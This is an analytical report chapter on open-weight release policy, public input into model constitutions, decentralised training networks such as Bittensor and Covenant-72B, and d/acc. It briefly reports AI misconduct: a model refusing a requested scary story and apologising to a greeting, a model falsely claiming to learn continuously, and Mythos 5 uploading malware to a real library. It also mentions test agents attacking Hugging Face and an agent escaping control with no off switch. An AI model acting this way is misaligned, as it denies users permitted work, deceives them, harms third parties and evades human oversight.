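ChinaTechNews adds that approval for DeepSeek's online service does not count as approval to publish the weights. This is sensible, because the company can monitor the service and correct mistakes, but it cannot do this for copies of the weights that other people run.

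The levels are essentially a marginal-risk test, and they have the same weakness. If Moonshot released a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. A stronger closed model from OpenAI could move another DeepSeek model from L3 to L2. DeepSeek's competitors therefore help decide what it may publish, and the least cautious of them can lower the standard for everyone. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but DeepSeek would have little reason to keep to it while others published more capable models.

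Governments could impose a common limit on which model weights may be published. A strict American law would stop American companies from publishing dangerous weights, but Americans could still download Chinese models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not appear to cover open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

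The Manhattan Institute wants more American open-weight releases, with safety conditions. AI companies have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. Independent evaluation would be an improvement on review by a company's own ethics committee, and the releases would give users an alternative to Chinese models. But a fixed schedule would pressure the evaluators to approve each model in time.

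China's government has the most direct influence over open weights, because it can regulate the companies that publish the most capable ones. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi called in the same speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing restricted releases, developers elsewhere could take over the market, so China would also need other governments to adopt similar rules.

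## Letting the public set a model's rules

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change its rules, but only in their own copy. Most people use models that a company runs, and the company writes one set of rules for everyone. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it. Although the experiment is old for AI research and the model was small, few later attempts have documented each step so fully. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) believe it produced the first language model trained on rules the public had written together.

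### A thousand Americans and 1,127 suggestions

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted off-topic and nonsensical suggestions. The sample therefore left out people who had taken no interest in AI but might still be affected by it.

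Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant normally had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before proposing one. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, nonsensical and hateful statements, as well as ideas that a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. On average, each participant had voted on at most about a seventh of them, and the organisers did not hold a vote on the finished constitution.

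### From votes to principles

If a simple majority had been enough, the larger of two camps could have decided everything. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, with about 65% and 35% of the participants. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

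A statement that everyone in group A supports and everyone in group B rejects has 65% support overall but scores 0. A statement that 85% of each group supports scores about 0.72.

The organisers started with the highest-scoring statements and worked down until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's own constitution, because they worried that training might fail with a very different document. If that constitution had been slightly longer, they would have included public ideas with less support.

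The cut-off is also less exact than it looks. If participants had spread their votes evenly across the statements, each statement would have received fewer than 140 votes, under 50 of them from the smaller group. Support measured among 50 people can easily be five percentage points too high or too low, which is enough to put a borderline statement on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

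Merging statements hid how much people cared about each idea. Three separate statements against AI ruling or controlling people became one principle. Anthropic's own constitution was repetitive, and nearly all of the last 15 of its 58 principles dealt with an AI's self-interest or threats to humanity. The organisers had a reason to merge, since participants might have repeated an idea only because they hadn't seen the earlier version. But Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the organisers were not sure merging was the right choice.

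### What the new rules changed

To train a model on a constitution, developers have it write two answers to the same prompt. A second model picks the answer that better fits one of the constitution's principles. The developers use many such choices to train a scoring system, then adjust the original model until its answers score well.

Anthropic trained two models this way, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. Everything else was identical, so any systematic difference between the two models should come from the rules.

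| Measure | Model with public rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point lead means people would judge the model with Anthropic's rules more harmless in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's own account reports no significant difference.

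The model with public rules was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with particularly large improvements for disability and physical appearance. One of the public's principles was that answers should be accessible to disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. This is the best result of the experiment, because outsiders noticed something the company had missed and the model probably improved as a result.

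The model applied other principles in ways that participants probably did not want. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response, and the model refused to write a scary story for a user who wanted one. Another was to favour answers that showed learning from mistakes. When someone asked the model whether it could learn new things, it claimed to be learning continuously, even though several other principles required it to be truthful. The model with Anthropic's rules correctly answered that it could not learn from its conversations. Participants could have objected to both results if the organisers had shown them examples of the model's behaviour.

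The organisers also had to make choices that no constitution covered. Early versions of both models gave so much weight to avoiding harm that they apologised for their behaviour when someone said "hey". The developers reduced that weight until the models were less annoying. A company that controls this weight can greatly change how a model behaves without changing its rules.

Anthropic could overrule the participants at every stage. It kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it chose to add one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution of its widely used Claude 3 models.

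### Asking about answers instead of rules

OpenAI tried a different method two years later. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant was given between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not vote on rules or read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

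A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% is hard to interpret as support for OpenAI's rules, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model applied them.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. In the second, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, including how to treat indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but a researcher cannot read the explanations of a million people.

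Asking about specific answers avoids the "least scary" problem, because people can see what they are choosing. It also gives more power to whoever selects the prompts, which in this case was OpenAI. The company did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest. They considered risks that a person ranking one answer would not see, such as mass political manipulation. Such risks are a fair reason for not following every preference. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, so the public has the least influence over those rules.

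### Consulting specialists in 2026

Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official, before publishing a new, 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* reports that the company has also spent months talking to religious scholars and philosophers. These people may give better advice than a thousand strangers who each spend a few minutes on the question, but Anthropic chose them, and nobody else can hold them to account. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, one of the reviewers, noted that the company does not claim its constitution comes "from the governed".

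Companies already give different answers to questions the public might have a view on. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare in a code of conduct it published for its AI in September, while Anthropic describes itself in its constitution as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes public forums that Meta began with Stanford University and that have since grown to include other companies. Rose, who used to work at Meta, says that many early experiments were treated as "nice to have" and remained separate from the decisions that mattered. None of the public exercises reported in 2026 has clearly changed a deployed model.

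Even a company that adopts all of the public's rules cannot guarantee that its models will follow them. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had checked whether the model in the 2023 experiment followed particular principles. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution. During one task, Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library.

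### Minorities and manipulation

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the 2023 process was a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this objection, because it prevented either camp from imposing its views on the other. But it protects only groups that Polis can identify from their votes. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of each camp, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, which equals the highest score in the experiment.

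The organisers did not analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their results cannot show whether this happened. A better process could recruit extra people from groups that a rule is likely to affect, or let those groups challenge the rule before it takes effect.

The same formula could also give an organised minority a veto. If enough people coordinate their votes for Polis to treat them as a separate group, and all of them reject a statement, its score falls to zero however everyone else votes. Recruiting participants through a survey company makes this difficult. Open consultations can reach many more people. More than 18,000 took part in one on Polis in Finland in 2024, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). But open consultations would need a reliable way to stop one person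 or AI system from voting many times.

Organisers can influence the result without cheating, through the statements they supply at the start. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that their 21 starting statements made much difference, because they were a small part of the final 275. Yet at least nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution in almost the same words, sometimes merged with similar suggestions, and five of those nine originally came from Anthropic's constitution. People did vote for them, so the agreement was real, but the roughly 50% overlap between the two constitutions is weaker evidence that the public reached the company's conclusions independently than it would be without those starting statements.

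Filtering for consensus also removes the questions on which people most need a fair decision. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should prioritise the common good or individual rights. Neither position reached consensus, so the constitution left the matter to the model and the company that trained it.

### Building a model in common

In each of these experiments, a company consulted people but kept the authority to decide. Community ownership could give people more power, because a company that doesn't own the model cannot ignore the public.

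BigScience, an early attempt at this, was a volunteer project coordinated by Hugging Face, with more than 1,000 researchers from many countries. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that could write in 46 languages. The participants formed working groups, agreed on an ethical charter and chose the training data. French public bodies provided an estimated €3 million worth of time on a supercomputer near Paris. Anyone could download BLOOM's weights under a licence that prohibited a list of harmful uses.

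Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, so outsiders can examine far more of it than they can of most open-weight models. The developers also wrote a charter for its behaviour that draws on Swiss political traditions such as consensus.

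| | A company's model after public consultation | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the rules? | The company | The researchers who took part | The Swiss institutions |
| Who pays? | Investors and customers | Mainly French taxpayers, plus volunteers' time | Mainly Swiss taxpayers |
| What can users do if they dislike the rules? | Complain or switch to another model | Alter their own copy, within the licence | Alter their own copy |

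BLOOM and Apertus don't belong to their users the way a cooperative belongs to its members. A nurse in Lyon had no vote on BLOOM's charter unless she joined the project, and a Swiss taxpayer can influence Apertus only indirectly, through the politicians who fund the institutions that developed it. Both can change their own copy of the model, but this gives them no say over other people's copies.

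Control over one's own copy can even conflict with collective rule. If citizens vote that a model must refuse to help with fraud, a fraudster with the weights can train the refusal away. To enforce a shared rule, someone has to keep control of the model, and the public then needs power over whoever that is. (Voting by people who hold a network's digital tokens is another approach, with problems of its own.)

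Lack of money limits public models more than governance does. By the 6ND estimate, BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 80 times the Apertus figure. A public model can give a hospital or government an alternative to a foreign supplier, but it gives the public no control over the frontier models that cause the most concern.

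### A binding say for citizens

Governments could give the public real authority over a model's rules without owning the model. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted to sell a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three.

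This would give citizens power that no company could take away, and random selection makes the council harder for any party or lobby to capture. But members would choose among documents that others had drafted, and the government and industry experts who briefed them beforehand could shape the outcome. Developers could also use different rules for models they sell elsewhere or keep for themselves, including agents in internal tests, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

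Most citizens' assemblies have only advised. About 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after discussions that included AI. The Commission says these will inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. President Macron went further with a French assembly on climate change, promising to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he then weakened or dropped many of them.

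British Columbia offers a stronger model. In 2004 about 160 randomly chosen citizens designed a new voting system. The provincial government had agreed in advance to put their proposal to a referendum, so politicians could not simply ignore it. Nearly 58% of voters supported the proposal, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

A parliament could use the same approach to decide whether a company should train a more dangerous model at all, a decision that all these experiments left out. Participants in 2023 could say how a chatbot should behave, and those in 2025 could say which answers they preferred, but neither group could stop a company from training its next model. A law could forbid training above a certain level of capability or compute until an assembly had heard the evidence and approved the conditions, perhaps with a referendum to confirm its decision.

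Citizens who cannot judge the technical evidence themselves could rely on expert witnesses, as juries do. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to decide what chance other people should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software. An assembly would probably be too slow to approve each training run, so it would have to set conditions in advance and leave a regulator to apply them.

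A national citizens' assembly's authority would end at the border. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) call for a worldwide assembly to counter competition between states. It could show governments that people in rival countries share their citizens' fears, but it could not stop a training run in the United States or China unless those governments gave it the power. A national assembly with a binding mandate is more realistic, but if American citizens voted to stop, their government would still need China to do the same.

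## Training models on a network without a central owner

A citizens' assembly depends on a government or company to carry out its decisions. Some developers want to avoid that dependence by training models on hardware from many contributors, with no single owner who could overrule the rest. The best example is Covenant-72B, a language model that the company Covenant AI published in March 2026. Participants used their own chips, communicated over the internet and earned digital tokens for their work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the largest of its kind so far.

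Decentralised training uses similar techniques to the distributed training behind GPT-4.5, but is meant to work without a coordinating organisation. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network can still have a centre if one server combines everyone's work or one organisation tells each computer what to do.

### How strangers can train one model

In ordinary training, chips share their adjustments to the model after every step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

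Low-communication training makes the exchanges between participants rarer and smaller. In the Covenant run, each participant had a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps. The participant's computer then sent a compressed list of the largest changes to the model. It kept the smaller changes and added them to those of the next round, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually become large enough to send. Everyone averaged the same set of updates and started the next round with identical models.

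A complete update would take up 288 gigabytes, at four bytes for each of the 72 billion parameters. Compression made it more than 146 times smaller, or about 2 gigabytes. Participants also sent updates only once every 30 steps, so they exchanged roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full updates after every step. Each round was 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

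### Paying people nobody knows

In an open network, some participants are likely to be careless or to cheat. Covenant AI organised its run through Bittensor, a network that has its own token, TAO, and records payments on a blockchain, a public ledger. Bittensor consists of markets called subnets, each with its own task. "Miners" do the task, "validators" score their work, and the network pays both with newly issued tokens. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that miners and validators each received 41% of these tokens at the time, and the subnet's owner received 18%.

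*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Covenant-72B team's earlier trial of its scoring system, Gauntlet, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator measures how well the model predicts a sample of text before and after adding a participant's update, and gives higher scores to updates that improve the predictions more.

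Someone could still copy another participant's work and claim the reward. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each participant some text to train on, then tests their update on both assigned and unassigned text. An honest participant's update should improve the model most on the assigned text. If it improves the model more on the unassigned text, the participant gets a negative score. Gauntlet also adjusts the size of each update so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

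Scoring updates is a clever way to pay for useful work without knowing who did it. But the score mainly measures how well the model predicts text. It doesn't show whether the model is becoming dangerous, and it might not detect a backdoor in an update that also improves the predictions.

Figures for the number of participants depend on what is counted. On average, 24.4 participants sent an update in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9 of those updates, with a maximum of 20. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 registered identities that contributed at some point during the run. They treat this as the minimum number of participants because identities can change hands. However, one company could have registered several identities, so the number of independent contributors could be smaller.

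Anyone could join without permission, but they needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which excluded nearly all hobbyists. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160. Fithian estimated more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra.

### Results against older models

The table compares Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and with two models trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama 2 and K2 from the research project LLM360 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The compute figures are 6ND estimates.

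| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| Difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
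| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and Llama 2 on two. It came close to Llama 2 with a little over half the training compute, although better training text may have helped, and the team acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully controlled. It did far better than models from earlier decentralised runs. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another network, scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%.

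But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B. The assistant version of Covenant-72B solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2's assistant version. The small model in Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public rules solved about 86% of the same set, though perhaps under different test conditions.

### Could a network catch up with the frontier?

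Covenant-72B's training compute was

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about as much as BLOOM used four years earlier and less than a tenth of what Apertus used. It is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The gap could close if decentralised runs kept growing faster. According to Epoch AI, they have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about 5-fold. The gap would then shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would disappear in

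log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI itself estimates that closing the gap would take five and a half years, which implies a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. But it does not expect the two trends to continue for that long.

A network would struggle to get enough hardware to catch up. After five years at these rates, both kinds of run would use about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI looked at two of the largest networks ever assembled. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to medical research, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, which is around the level of GPT-4. The equipment that supports Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and AI chips of the same value could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a five-hundredth of what a network would need to catch up.

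Epoch AI thinks decentralised training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their fast growth could therefore last three to six years. But at its growth rate of 20-fold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years.

Growth in the compute used for decentralised training may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. That is roughly 5-fold growth a year, no faster than growth in frontier training compute. Two runs are weak evidence, but they show how much the 20-fold figure depends on the tiny projects at the start of the period. A network also has to keep attracting participants. When fewer people than expected took part in the Covenant run, the team had to lengthen the training schedule.

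Larger networks are also less efficient, because copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what they have learned. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group of computers to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continued, a network of 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

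Large companies can use any training method developed for these networks, and they have far more hardware. A network is therefore very unlikely to train the world's best model this decade. It could still train a model comparable to the frontier models of a few years earlier, and such a model may be capable enough to matter.

### What supporters hope to gain

The main attraction of this approach is independence from the companies that own large data centres. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) say that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier, and they want more people to be able to train AI without relying on a big cloud company. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power.

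Networks might also use data that its owners would never give to an AI company. A carmaker could train a shared model on driving records kept on its own computers and send only the resulting update. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage here and could help countries cooperate without sending data across borders. The network would still need extra protection, because an update can reveal information about the data used to produce it.

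Covenant-72B delivers only some of this. Its weights are public under a permissive licence, so nobody can cut a user off. But the training text came from public collections, so the run did not test the use of private data. The participants depended on Nvidia's chips and on storage from the American company Cloudflare. They also earned tokens for their computing power, which is not the same as owning the model or having a say in how it behaves.

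### Who is really in charge?

Participants supplied the computing power for Covenant-72B but controlled little else.

| Part of the run | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The participants, at least 70 over the whole run |
| Model design, training text and schedule | Covenant AI |
| Which updates went into the model | A validator running Gauntlet |
| Storage for the updates | Cloudflare |
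| Changes to the blockchain's rules | The holders of three keys at the Opentensor Foundation, which helped create Bittensor |

Token networks usually give more influence to people who "stake" (lock up) more tokens in the network. Lui and Sun examined stakes in all 64 subnets that Bittensor had between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake and could together have taken control of the scoring.

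Stake also seemed to affect miners' rewards more than the quality of their work did. Rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with quality scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

These figures need some caution. They count wallets rather than people, and an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one wallet, while a rich investor may use several. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Bittensor changed its rules the day after their data end. Lui and Sun did find that stakes were less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

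The problem extends beyond Bittensor. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, finds that common rules for registering, staking and delegating tokens all tend to concentrate voting power. Delegation, for example, lets busy people hand their votes to someone who follows the issues, but a popular delegate can collect a large number of votes.

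One possible remedy is quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens would get 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But if the richer person split the tokens among 100 wallets, each wallet would get 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. This system therefore works only if the network can identify its members, which is difficult when anyone may join anonymously. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists quadratic voting among several options whose value for governing AI is unclear. The survey also calls it an open question whether users, safety researchers, investors and affected communities should all have a vote, and how much each vote should count.

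Nobody currently votes on Bittensor's rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, all upgrades go through three keys. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any two of the three keyholders can change or pause the blockchain. All three work for the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. A separate organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that add new entries to the blockchain.

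Bittensor is developing a replacement. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), the key holders would first approve a change, and a panel of up to 32 members could then cancel it. Half the seats would go to the largest stakeholders and half to the owners of the most valuable subnets. If every seat were filled, 17 votes against would stop a change, but if the panel did nothing, the change would take effect after 24 hours. Only a selected group of at most 20 people could propose changes, and the miners who supply the computing power would have no seats of their own. This would be better than relying on three anonymous employees, but it would mostly give power to people who already have a lot of it. Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, is aiming for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

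### The dispute of April 2026

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April, about a month after publishing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He said Steeves effectively controlled the three keys and had punished Covenant AI by stopping token payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to pressure it.

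Steeves replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he had no power to stop payments and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledges that he temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, and says he did so because Dare was removing honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim about the keys.

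These statements don't show who was right about the punishments. Bittensor's documents support Dare's broader complaint that a few people can change the rules for everyone, but they don't show that Steeves controls those people. He had stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation in February.

The quarrel between the two founders also showed how much the network depended on Covenant AI. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, and everyone who had earned it lost money. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026) reports that Astrid Intelligence, a company involved in Bittensor, said a departing "prominent subnet operator", evidently Covenant AI, had then sold a large part of its holdings.

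Other teams still train models on Bittensor. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release from the organisers of a Bittensor conference, reports a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on graphics cards made for gaming PCs. Many more people own these cards than own B200s, but the model is only a ninth the size of Covenant-72B.

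### The missing off switch

The central controls that disappoint supporters of decentralisation also make it possible to stop a training run. Covenant AI's validator could have rejected every update, Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts, and the key holders could have paused the blockchain. A fully decentralised network would have no such controls.

Kryś and colleagues describe a possible network in which computers would coordinate directly, check each other's work and reorganise themselves whenever one dropped out. They report that developers of these networks recognise the "no off-switch" problem but have found no clear solution.

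If tests halfway through a training run showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company's directors could end the run that day. On a fully decentralised network, each participant would have to decide separately whether to leave. If 24 people were sending updates and the network could use only 20, four could leave in protest without slowing it down. The tokens they gave up would attract replacements. Covenant AI designed its rewards so that newcomers would quickly replace anyone who dropped out because of a technical fault, and newcomers would have the same incentive to replace someone who left for reasons of conscience.

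It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible for the damage. A victim might blame the programmers who wrote the software, the people who lent their chips or the investors who bought the tokens. These people could live in dozens of countries, and each could truthfully say that the model would have existed without them.

Developers are also working on networks that run trained models on scattered computers, which would weaken the control governments have through large computing clusters. If an agent escaped human control on such a network, there might be no provider to shut it down.

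Decentralised training is another route to proliferation, which would matter more if DeepSeek and other companies stopped publishing their best weights. A company can change its release policy, but a network that gives every participant a copy of the model has already released it to all of them. At present this adds very little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can download GLM-5.3, which is far more capable than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues recommend the marginal-risk test for this reason, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

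### What governments can do

An open network is easy to find, because it has to advertise for participants and Bittensor's payments are on a public ledger. It is harder to decide who must obey the law. For now, governments could require whoever launches a large run to accept legal responsibility for it and to keep a reliable way of stopping it. For Covenant-72B, that would have been Covenant AI. If the rule applied only to much larger runs than that one, small research projects could continue without the extra burden.

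A network with no organiser would leave governments with fewer options. They could make the owners of large servers responsible for the training runs they join, or pressure the exchanges where participants turn tokens into ordinary money. Both would work only in countries that enforced the rules. It would be much easier to require an off switch now, while networks still have organisers who can install one.

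Secret training runs by a single organisation are a separate problem and matter more for a treaty. MIRI's study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training methods weaken treaty limits based on cluster size, including the limit in MIRI's own draft. Rahman recommends combining chip registers with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

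A register still helps against such runs, because spreading chips over many sites does not reduce the number that a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls to remain useful, because frontier training will still take vast numbers of chips. They also want cloud companies to share information so that a customer cannot hide a large run by dividing it among several providers, but they warn that work on this is going too slowly.

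The more people know about a secret project, the more likely a whistleblower is to expose it. If 50 people know about an illegal run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Over two years, it falls to about 13%. People who join a criminal project are probably less than 2% likely to report it each year, unless the reward for reporting is good.

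These measures would all weaken if people became able to train dangerous models on networks of ordinary home computers, which governments could hardly monitor without intruding on millions of innocent people. Kryś and colleagues therefore support more research on making society resilient to capable models that nobody can recall.

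## Spreading defensive technology

Nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread, but people can make its possible targets harder to harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, built a programme called d/acc around this idea, introducing it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and answering his critics in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, and prefers those that do not put a government or company in charge of everyone's safety.

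### What the "d" stands for

The "acc" in d/acc is short for acceleration. Buterin was responding to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. A defensive technology, such as an air filter, helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them. A technology is decentralised if no central operator can withhold it, for instance because anyone can buy or build it. Democratic means that ordinary people can check and influence the systems that protect them. One example Buterin likes is Community Notes on X, which attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it. Differential means speeding up some technologies more than others.

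Buterin thinks defence and democracy support each other. Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attacking is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may end up ruling them.

Buterin disagrees with supporters of both unrestricted acceleration and central control. He argues that unrestricted acceleration might stop one group from dominating everyone else, but that it leaves attackers with the advantage and offers no protection if AI overpowers humans in general. He argues that central control fails when the central authority makes a mistake, and notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also rejects a general slowdown of technology, because delay leads to deaths and whoever cheats gets ahead.

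In nine polls in 2023, Vitalik Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would rather see one body develop advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that people who follow a founder of Ethereum would naturally distrust central authority. The polls are therefore poor evidence of what the public would think of a monopoly laboratory like MAGIC.

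### Who gains from a new technology

The offence-defence balance compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. If a defender must spend five dollars to cancel out one dollar spent on attack, the balance favours the attacker. Buterin divides the problem into four fields, and defenders face a different difficulty in each.

| Field | Defences Buterin favours | Why defence is difficult |
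|---|---|---|
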